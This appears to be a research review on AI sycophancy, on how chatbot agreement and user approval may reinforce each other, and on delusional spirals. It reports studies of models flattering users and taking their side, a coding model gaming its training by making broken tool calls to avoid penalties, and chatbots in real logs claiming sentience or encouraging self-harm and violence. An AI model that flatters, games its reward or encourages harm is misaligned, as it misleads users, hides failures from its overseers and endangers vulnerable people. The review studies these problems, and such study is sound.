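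The comparison with the parent doesn't fit the model, which gains no relief when the complaints stop. Its weights stay the same, so the end of the complaints can't make it give in sooner to the next user, or to the same user in a new chat with no saved memory or history.

After a model gives in once, it may well give in again later in the same chat, because its first concession is now part of the text. Anthropic reports that Claude has more difficulty changing direction after reading sycophantic replies as its own, because it tends to stay consistent with them. This resembles learning to give in, but it can happen even if the user keeps complaining. SPINE can't show whether giving in once makes a model give in sooner the next time, because each run ends when the model first gives in.

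A model may agree inappropriately before the user has complained about anything. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models without a user profile agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the writers seemed open to it. This difference appeared before anything had happened that could reward the model for agreeing.

Users' reactions could also reinforce the model's behaviour if such exchanges entered training. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release an improved version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made dissatisfied follow-up messages about 3% less common. If training penalises complaints, it reinforces whatever prevents them, which could be better code or a more soothing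 reply.

Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor corrected both behaviours. Neither was flattery, but both were closer to the parent's half of the cycle than anything within a chat, because consequences changed the model's later behaviour. Cursor pools the reactions of many users, but it is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would learn from a narrower group.

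### Is in-context adaptation reinforcement?

A model with fixed weights may not be reinforced by a conversation, but only be inferring what kind of conversation it is in. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that this is a chat in which the assistant cheers the user on, and each warm exchange is twice as likely in such a chat as in an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 7% after three warm exchanges, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The assistant's tone would hardly change at first, then change within a few messages. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found similar S-shaped curves when models read increasing numbers of examples of a persona. In this calculation, the user's thanks and the assistant's own earlier praise would both count as evidence rather than reward.

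The best support for the objection comes from factual questions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models on questions accompanied by a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They also moved about as far towards the user's wrong answer when told that only a private grader would see the reply as they did otherwise, although a model seeking the user's approval should have moved less.

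This is hard to reconcile with SPINE. In at least half of the collapses examined, the models' written reasoning still contained the correct position, and Tang and colleagues take this to mean that models choose to please the user. But the presence of the correct answer in the reasoning doesn't explain why the model dropped it. The two studies also apply very different pressure, and a single claim about a fact may work differently from 20 messages of pleading. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad didn't find consistent evidence that flattery and emotional validation share a mechanism with factual sycophancy, so the objection is weaker for those two behaviors.

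If rewards worked as reinforcers within a chat, reversing them should reverse their effect. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this with numerical scores on coding problems and a text-based science game. Models that saw their earlier attempts with the scores attached did better than models that started afresh. They did almost as well when the researchers reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out. In a second experiment, models did better with true scores than with either kind of false score or a fresh start in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and coding problem.

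Seeing the earlier attempts mattered more. In one model, it raised the share of answers that matched an earlier attempt from 16% to 34%, and the increase applied to bad attempts as well as good ones. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had concluded from similar improvements that models learn from rewards in context. Reversing the scores is a stronger test, because an improvement that persists can't depend much on them. However, Kwon's group used small and mid-sized models, and tested numerical scores rather than compliments.

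For flattery, this suggests that an assistant that has praised a user five times may do so a sixth time even if the user's response was lukewarm. Researchers could check by giving a model two versions of a chat with the same flattering and plain answers. The user would thank the model after the flattering answers in the first version and after the plain answers in the second. The thanks would be acting as a reinforcer only if the first version led to more flattery. Verplanck's experiment on roommates did not include this comparison.

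For now, the objection is mostly right about the model within a single chat. The user and model can still influence each other, because the model's answers can reinforce what the user does and the user's messages change the model's next answer. But only the user is known to learn from consequences, so reciprocal reinforcement in the strict sense requires training the model on the user's reactions.

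### What clearing the chat would show

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading a context is mathematically equivalent to making a small, temporary change to some of the model's weights. The practical difference from training is how long the change lasts. If a model has only inferred what kind of conversation it is in, clearing the context should return it to its starting point at once, without the gradual decline seen in extinction. If training has changed the stored weights, the model will be just as flattering in an empty chat, with every user, until further training changes them again.

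In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven small open models on two sets of factual questions after a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. Deleting that part of the conversation restored the original behaviour in all 14 combinations of model and question set. This result is nearly guaranteed, since the same weights given the same text produce the same probabilities.

Taking back the false claim usually failed to undo its effect. When the user admitted the mistake, or the model was told in a system message to disregard the pressure, only two or three of the 14 combinations fully recovered. The false claim was still in the text. A neutral summary that left out the user's advocacy worked in 11 of the 14. Larger models may recover better, but a user who writes "ignore what I said earlier" can't assume the model will do so.

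In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that long conversations can become "an echo chamber that you can't escape". Starting a new chat removes the earlier conversation's influence on the model, unless a stored profile carries over. But the user keeps what they have learned. If complaining worked in one chat, they can start the next one by telling the assistant not to be negative.

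## How an agreeable model changes its user's judgement and reliance

People who discuss a quarrel with an assistant that takes their side end up more certain that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose assistant criticises them. They also trust the agreeing assistant more and say they would use it again. There is far less evidence on whether they then use it more and more.

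### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Most of the human answers were popular Reddit comments, and a few came from advice columnists. GPT-4o labelled every answer, and the comparison used only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. Of the human answers that met this condition, 39% endorsed the action or plan.

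The headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, understates the difference, because the 49 is a number of percentage points. A 49% relative increase would put the models at about 58% on the advice questions, but the results for individual models in an earlier version of the paper average about 87%. That is 48 percentage points above the human rate, and more than twice as high.

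The figure of 49 appears to be an average over three sets of questions, and only the advice questions allow a fair comparison with people. The second set was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human figure was 0% because the researchers picked posts the forum had condemned. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of these, but there were no human answers for comparison.

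The advice result counts only answers that took an explicit side. The researchers dropped the rest, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and a similar share of the human ones. With those answers included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time on average, roughly twice the human rate of about 12%, although a small Mistral model and a small Qwen model were about level with people.

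### Asking a chatbot who was right

Cheng's group then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had sided against the poster. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. His sister-in-law finds out and spends the rest of the day in tears. Participants read a reply that either defended the man or criticised him. They rated how right they felt in his place and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

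In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the difference between people whose assistant agreed with them and people whose assistant didn't, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage of the second group's average.

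| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for people's own disputes, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. However, the experiment on those disputes is the closest to ordinary use. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

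Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also had 6% to 8% more trust in the assistant's competence and 6% to 9% more in its integrity, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Neither a warm, chatty style nor the label saying who had written the reply affected how right people felt. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much.

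One possible reason for the loss of goodwill is that the agreeing assistant mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. The critical assistant did so much more often.

The comparison is the weak point of these experiments. The critical assistant in the live chats had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", a harsher starting point than a sensible friend would take, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chats, so some participants were presumably in the right and agreeing with them was warranted.

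### Flattery compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, includes a neutral baseline, which Cheng's experiments lack. The researchers created it by having a second model remove validating language from ordinary answers. In one of their studies, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeing assistant didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they didn't consider that person's perspective less.

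The group's three-week trial produced a similar pattern. People whose assistant agreed with them were more certain of their views than people whose assistant challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral assistant. They also scored the same on intellectual humility and were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

These results suggest that a good part of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from the criticism. They don't contradict Cheng's findings, because blaming someone else is different from feeling you were right, and general humility is different from being willing to apologise to a particular person.

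The evidence that sycophantic models make opinions more extreme is also mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which a single sycophantic conversation left people with more extreme political views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chats with an ordinary model moderated the views of people who leaned one way, while chats with a more sycophantic model had no significant effect in either direction. In that case, the harm would be the sycophantic model's failure to moderate its users' views, which would leave them more extreme than users of the ordinary model even though their views hadn't changed.

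### Who wants an assistant that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and choose which one to keep talking to. The agreeing assistant was the most popular, and 54.6% of people chose it, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

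After trying all three assistants, 45% of participants preferred the neutral or challenging one. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity. A company that gave every user the most popular style would not be giving nearly half of them their first choice.

Some of the apparent demand for flattery may be a dislike of coldness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four styles of assistant. Users rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary assistant's ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. An ordinary assistant may already flatter users enough to satisfy them, though.

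People's stated wishes also differ from their choices. Ibrahim's group surveyed 228 people, who said emotional support and recognition of their strengths mattered much more coming from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical information about equally from both. In a separate study, people who talked to the agreeing assistant rated it higher than a neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but not for information.

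Validation can also do people good. In the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the agreeing assistant than after talking to the other two. Sometimes the reassurance is also warranted. For example, a nurse who reports a dangerous colleague and then worries that she was disloyal may need to hear that she did the right thing. An assistant that always agrees would reassure her, but it would also reassure the colleague she reported.

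### Three trials over several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the first large trial to follow people for a month. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They didn't vary how agreeable the model was.

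People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the change of season could explain both declines.

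The effects of the assigned conditions are less clear. Fang's group reported that both voices led to slightly less dependence than text. But this comparison adjusts for time spent, which the voices increased, so random assignment no longer fully protects it from confounding. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the same trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

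In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a Llama model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a pattern of its internal activity. Its answers ranged from cold and formal to full of jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. In the study, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with the model every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Warmth of this kind doesn't require agreement, so the trial is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

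After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder about their conversations ending, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" growing while "liking" fades, a split that psychologists associate with addiction.

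Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so they may simply have been sad that it was ending. People also get sadder in the last week of a holiday they have enjoyed.

Kirk's group also sorted people by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Because both trends are noisy, some people would fall into this group even if nobody were becoming dependent. In the randomised comparison, which is better evidence, about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When people with a relationship-seeking version also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

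The moderately relationship-seeking versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, and the most extreme version did worse. Developers who kept making a model warmer in this way would eventually lose users' approval, though the study places the typical model of 2025 below the level of warmth where that starts.

After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were no better or worse off emotionally or socially than those who had used the cold ones. They were in a slightly better mood just after each conversation, but this benefit faded.

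The trial by Ibrahim's group is the most direct test of the effect of agreement itself. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or had none. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People were more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but in the agreeing group this gap narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral group. The agreeing group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small.

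They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The researchers' explanation is that friends began to seem worse by comparison. In another study by the same researchers, people who had just talked to the agreeing assistant expected to have to work harder to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

Participants in this trial felt increasingly understood by the assistant from week to week, and the feeling grew fastest with the agreeing version. The software wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the change was in the users, not in what the assistant knew about them. Kirk's participants, however, felt less understood as the month went on, even by the relationship-seeking versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it's hard to know which result would hold for an ordinary user.

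### Saying you'll come back and coming back

Cheng's paper bases the "dependence" in its title on participants' ratings of how much they trusted the assistant and how likely they were to use it again, but the study did not check whether they did. People often predict their own behaviour poorly, and a participant who has just had a pleasant chat may give a high rating and never use the assistant again.

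Studies that recorded behaviour give little sign that use grows. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective assistant and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, even though they rated the objective assistant lower for respect. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants could continue for as long as they liked after their five minutes, but they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and this barely changed over the four weeks. Individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, so the stable overall average could hide a few people whose use was increasing.

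Kirk's group measured attachment by letting participants spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI when the study ended, and 44% did. Those who had talked to it for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had talked to it once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups. On average, the relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than the cold ones. People may also say goodbye out of affection or good manners, and doing so once doesn't show that they would come back to the AI every evening.

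The trials by Kirk's and Ibrahim's groups weren't well suited to detecting a rise in use because they set the number of sessions in advance. To find out whether agreement makes people return more often, researchers would have to give some people an agreeable assistant and others a neutral one, let them choose whether to use it, and count how often they open the app over the following months.

### People who use chatbots for company

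In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for more than a month. These people had already chosen to come back to the service. The researchers also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated.

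Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), about the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships in the same analysis (−0.47). The gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively, and among those more willing to tell them private things.

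More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. Many users also described benefits in their own words, including emotional support, less loneliness and a better mood. Others reported overuse, emotional dependence and withdrawal from people. The reported benefits are evidence against treating all heavy use as harmful.

The survey measured users only once, so it can't show whether companionship made people unhappy or unhappy people sought companionship. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than these data allow. Long-standing users also reported more intensive use, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with a reinforcement cycle. But the sample didn't include people who had quit, so the pattern is equally consistent with casual users getting bored and leaving.

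*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. The study offers better evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek company from chatbots, and doing so seemed to make them lonelier later. Something else, such as a divorce, could still have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

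### Praise or relief?

An agreeable assistant could bring people back in two ways. The man with the sock business might return for the praise (positive reinforcement). A woman who can't sleep because she may have offended a friend might return for relief, because the assistant told her she had done nothing wrong the last time she had such a worry (negative reinforcement). Relief from loneliness could work the same way.

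The trials of agreeing assistants fit the first route somewhat better. Ibrahim's group found that feeling understood accounted for 59% of people's shift towards the AI as a source of advice, finding the conversation helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%. (These overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) Greater certainty didn't explain the shift, which counts against relief from doubt. But the researchers measured these feelings without controlling them, so the percentages are weak evidence of cause. Feeling understood could also be a relief for people who rarely feel that way.

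Relief from loneliness has more support from studies of companion users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company, and loneliness came first in the year-long study. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" (Stanford University, 2026). It briefly eases loneliness without providing what a friendship would, so the person is soon lonely again and has the same reason to return. However, this route would predict stronger effects in people with weaker social ties, and Ibrahim's three-week trial did not find them.

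The two routes predict different patterns of use. If the woman comes back for relief, she should open the app mostly on bad nights and lose interest when she's content, but if she comes back for praise, her use should depend much less on how her day went. Researchers could test this by asking people how lonely or worried they are at random moments and comparing the answers with the app's logs. Until someone does, the evidence suggests that praise influences which assistant people prefer and loneliness influences who seeks company from one, but it doesn't establish that either increases use.

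### Is "behavioural addiction" justified?

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like compulsive gaming. They list its main features as preoccupation, a need for increasing use, loss of control, distress when stopping, and harm to other parts of life. They note that chatbots could be unusually reinforcing because they are always available, respond at once and carry little social risk.

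The evidence comes from one patient, a 30-year-old software developer. Over several months, she went from occasionally using a chatbot for emotional support to using it for several hours a day, often late at night. She talked less to her husband, slept badly and eventually became psychotic, believing that he was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. She recovered over several weeks with medication, sleep, psychotherapy and less time on the chatbot.

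The escalation and the harm are consistent with addiction. But she also had an unhappy marriage, a two-year-old who was often ill, and a demanding job to return to. The treatment also changed several things at once. Treuer and Incze accept that a developing illness may lead people to use chatbots, rather than chatbot use leading to the illness.

Ordinary users in the trials showed few signs of addiction. Average use didn't escalate in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI. Kirk's participants were sad to stop, but four weeks of using a relationship-seeking AI did no measurable harm to their emotional health. Ibrahim's participants didn't see less of their friends. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may do harm mainly by taking time from healthier activities, which could be a problem even for someone who can stop.

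The evidence doesn't justify describing most users as "addicted", or even as "dependent" if that means reliance that persists despite harm or crowds out other people. These terms may still fit a few people, but these trials were far too small to find them. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. A problem affecting one user in 10,000 would therefore affect more than 100,000 people, but a trial of 2,000 would most likely include none of them.

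## When the two-way loop grows and when it settles

Users' approval can make a model more agreeable, and an agreeable model may make its users more inclined to reward agreement. Whether this loop grows or settles depends on how strong the two effects are and how quickly each one fades. Similarly, a microphone near a loudspeaker howls only if the volume is high enough, and otherwise the echo dies away.

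### A small model of the loop

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let s be the model's excess agreement, meaning how much more often it agrees than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Let u be the user's excess reward for agreement, such as how much likelier the user is to thank the assistant for an agreeing answer than for a plain one. The values in the next round are

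s′ = (1 − δ)s + αu

u′ = (1 − η)u + γs

Here δ is the share of the excess agreement that disappears each round, perhaps because the developer corrects it or the user opens a new chat. η is the share of the user's excess reward that fades each round, which might be high if the novelty wears off or if blunt friends keep the user grounded. α is how strongly the user affects the model, and γ is how strongly the model affects the user. A round can be one exchange in a chat or one training cycle, and the four numbers would differ between the two.

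If the excess agreement stayed at s, the user's reward u would settle at γs/η, where the amount added, γs, equals the amount that fades, ηu. That much reward can sustain excess agreement of αu/δ, which is s multiplied by αγ/(δη). If αγ is less than δη, the loop can't sustain s, and the disturbance fades. If αγ is greater than δη, both s and u grow until they reach a ceiling, since a model can agree at most 100% of the time.

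Suppose δ and η are both 0.2 and α is 0.3. Then δη is 0.04, and the loop settles if γ is 0.1 (αγ = 0.03) but grows if γ is 0.15 (αγ = 0.045). The table shows the excess agreement after a single disturbance that sets s to 0.1 while u is zero.

| Round | No effect on the user (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.091 |
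| 100 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.167 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.558 |

Even in the growing case, agreement falls for the first seven rounds, because the user's reward has to build up from zero. After ten rounds, flattery appears to be wearing off in both loops. In a short study, a slowly growing loop could therefore look like one that is settling.

A loop that settles can still do harm. Suppose something pushes s up by 0.01 every round, such as a standing instruction to be encouraging. If the model has no effect on the user, s settles at 0.05, where the 20% that fades each round equals the push. With γ at 0.1, u settles at half of s, so 0.2s = 0.15s + 0.01 and s settles at 0.2, four times as high as without the loop. If γ is 0.12, still below the threshold, s settles at 0.5. Small differences between users could therefore change s a lot when the loop is close to its threshold.

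Nobody has measured all four numbers for the same users and model, and γ is especially uncertain. Cheng's participants rated agreeing replies more highly, but that is evidence about u rather than γ. γ is positive only if exposure to flattery makes later flattery more rewarding. Exposure could also make it less rewarding, as when the appeal of Kirk's relationship-seeking versions shrank over a month. If γ is −0.1, the same push leaves s at about 0.03, lower than it would be with no loop.

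Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, found a similar threshold in a model of belief. Their variable H is the logarithm of the odds that a user gives to a delusional view over a realistic one. When the user has no prior bias towards either view, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The feedback strength a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user loves flattery, and r is how readily the user returns to being undecided. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is close to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large, which keeps H from growing without limit. If a is less than 2r, the user drifts back to neutral. If a is greater than 2r, neutrality is unstable and the user settles into one of two self-sustaining beliefs.

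With r at 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. Under the equation, the user becomes about 74% sure at a = 1.2 and 90% sure at a = 2, in whichever view they initially leaned towards. Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate a from real conversations, so we don't know from the model which side of the threshold real users are on. But a is a product, so it falls to zero if either the echo or the love of flattery does.

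### How a rational user can end up deluded

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. In one of their examples, she wonders whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picked at random in line with her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
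2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, which reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each piece of evidence shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5.

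She starts out undecided, and the researchers counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. That takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones, because 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as π rose, and were already significantly more common at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all conversations ended in a spiral, because the chatbot led the user to whichever opinion she stated first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to her opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level.

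Early luck matters so much in the model because the first reply changes the odds for the next one. Suppose π is 0.8. While she is undecided, 48% of replies support the falsehood. One misleading reply makes her 60% sure of it, so she states it more often, and the share of replies supporting it rises to 56%. If the first reply is accurate instead, the share falls to 40%. But if π is below one in six, most replies support the truth even when she is almost certain of the falsehood. She can then spiral only through an unlucky run of misleading replies. This is similar to the case where αγ is below δη and a disturbance fades.

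Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that states only facts but chooses them to please the user. This reduced spirals without eliminating them. When the user voices the falsehood, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it. A chatbot that always flatters will report that piece, whereas an impartial one would give her misleading evidence only 40% of the time. However, if the flattering chatbot is limited to true evidence, she has to be about 71% sure of the falsehood before its next reply is more likely to mislead her than correct her. If it can make things up, she only has to think the falsehood is more likely than the truth.

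In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as they talk. Spirals became far rarer, but some sycophantic chatbots still caused more of them than an impartial one did. The rate of spirals declined once π reached 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. With this user, selected facts caused more spirals than invented ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

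An informed user who starts undecided and reasons correctly about how the chatbot behaves has at most a one in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. So in this model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger. But real people reason less well, and a general warning wouldn't teach them exactly how a chatbot chooses its evidence.

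The more serious limitation for a theory of reciprocal reinforcement is that π never changes. The user's opinions affect what the chatbot says next, but her approval doesn't make it more sycophantic. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. This feedback made spirals faster and could produce sycophancy on its own.

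Experimental evidence also counts against applying the simulation directly to ordinary users. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* moderated people's leanings across 30 kinds of decision, even though it raised 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. About 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart. People may already know the arguments for their own side, so the opposing ones could be more informative. These were separate conversations about separate decisions, though, and a belief that someone discusses with a chatbot for months may develop differently.

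### Technological *folie à deux*

*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are excluding him. The chatbot has learned to please people and adapts to what he writes, so it treats his suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. His firmer statement then becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply.

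He may also come to see the chatbot as a friend and spend less time with people who would question him. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for example, tend to become confident on little evidence. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics.

The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and each chatbot followed one of six styles, such as reinforcing paranoia or asking questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

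A one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.37-point rise in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's paranoia predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's. Both estimates account for how paranoid each party already was. In the small model, these effects would be γ and α, with a product of about 0.17. If both parties' paranoia faded at the same rate, the loop would grow only if each lost less than about 41% of its paranoia per round. So effects in both directions don't by themselves show that a loop escalates.

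The simulation shows that a language model can respond in this way to text written by another copy of itself, but it can't show that people would respond as the simulated users did. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their proposal as speculative. Some psychiatrists point out that radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A chatbot could similarly supply the details of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

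### What followed what in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the model was known, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. Some of the people believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. One planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

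A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours. The researchers then compared what happened in the three messages after a given behaviour with what usually happened:

- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.
- After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent itself as sentient.
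- After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.
- After the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases. The paper gives the share in which it encouraged violence as 33% in one place and 17% in another.

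The first two patterns fit a model that follows the user's lead. They give less support to a single spiral in which everything escalates together, because users endorsed fewer delusions than usual just after expressing romantic interest. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already inclined to have a long conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

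The sample limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, others had appeared in the press, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots as much but weren't harmed. One person supplied 31% of the messages.

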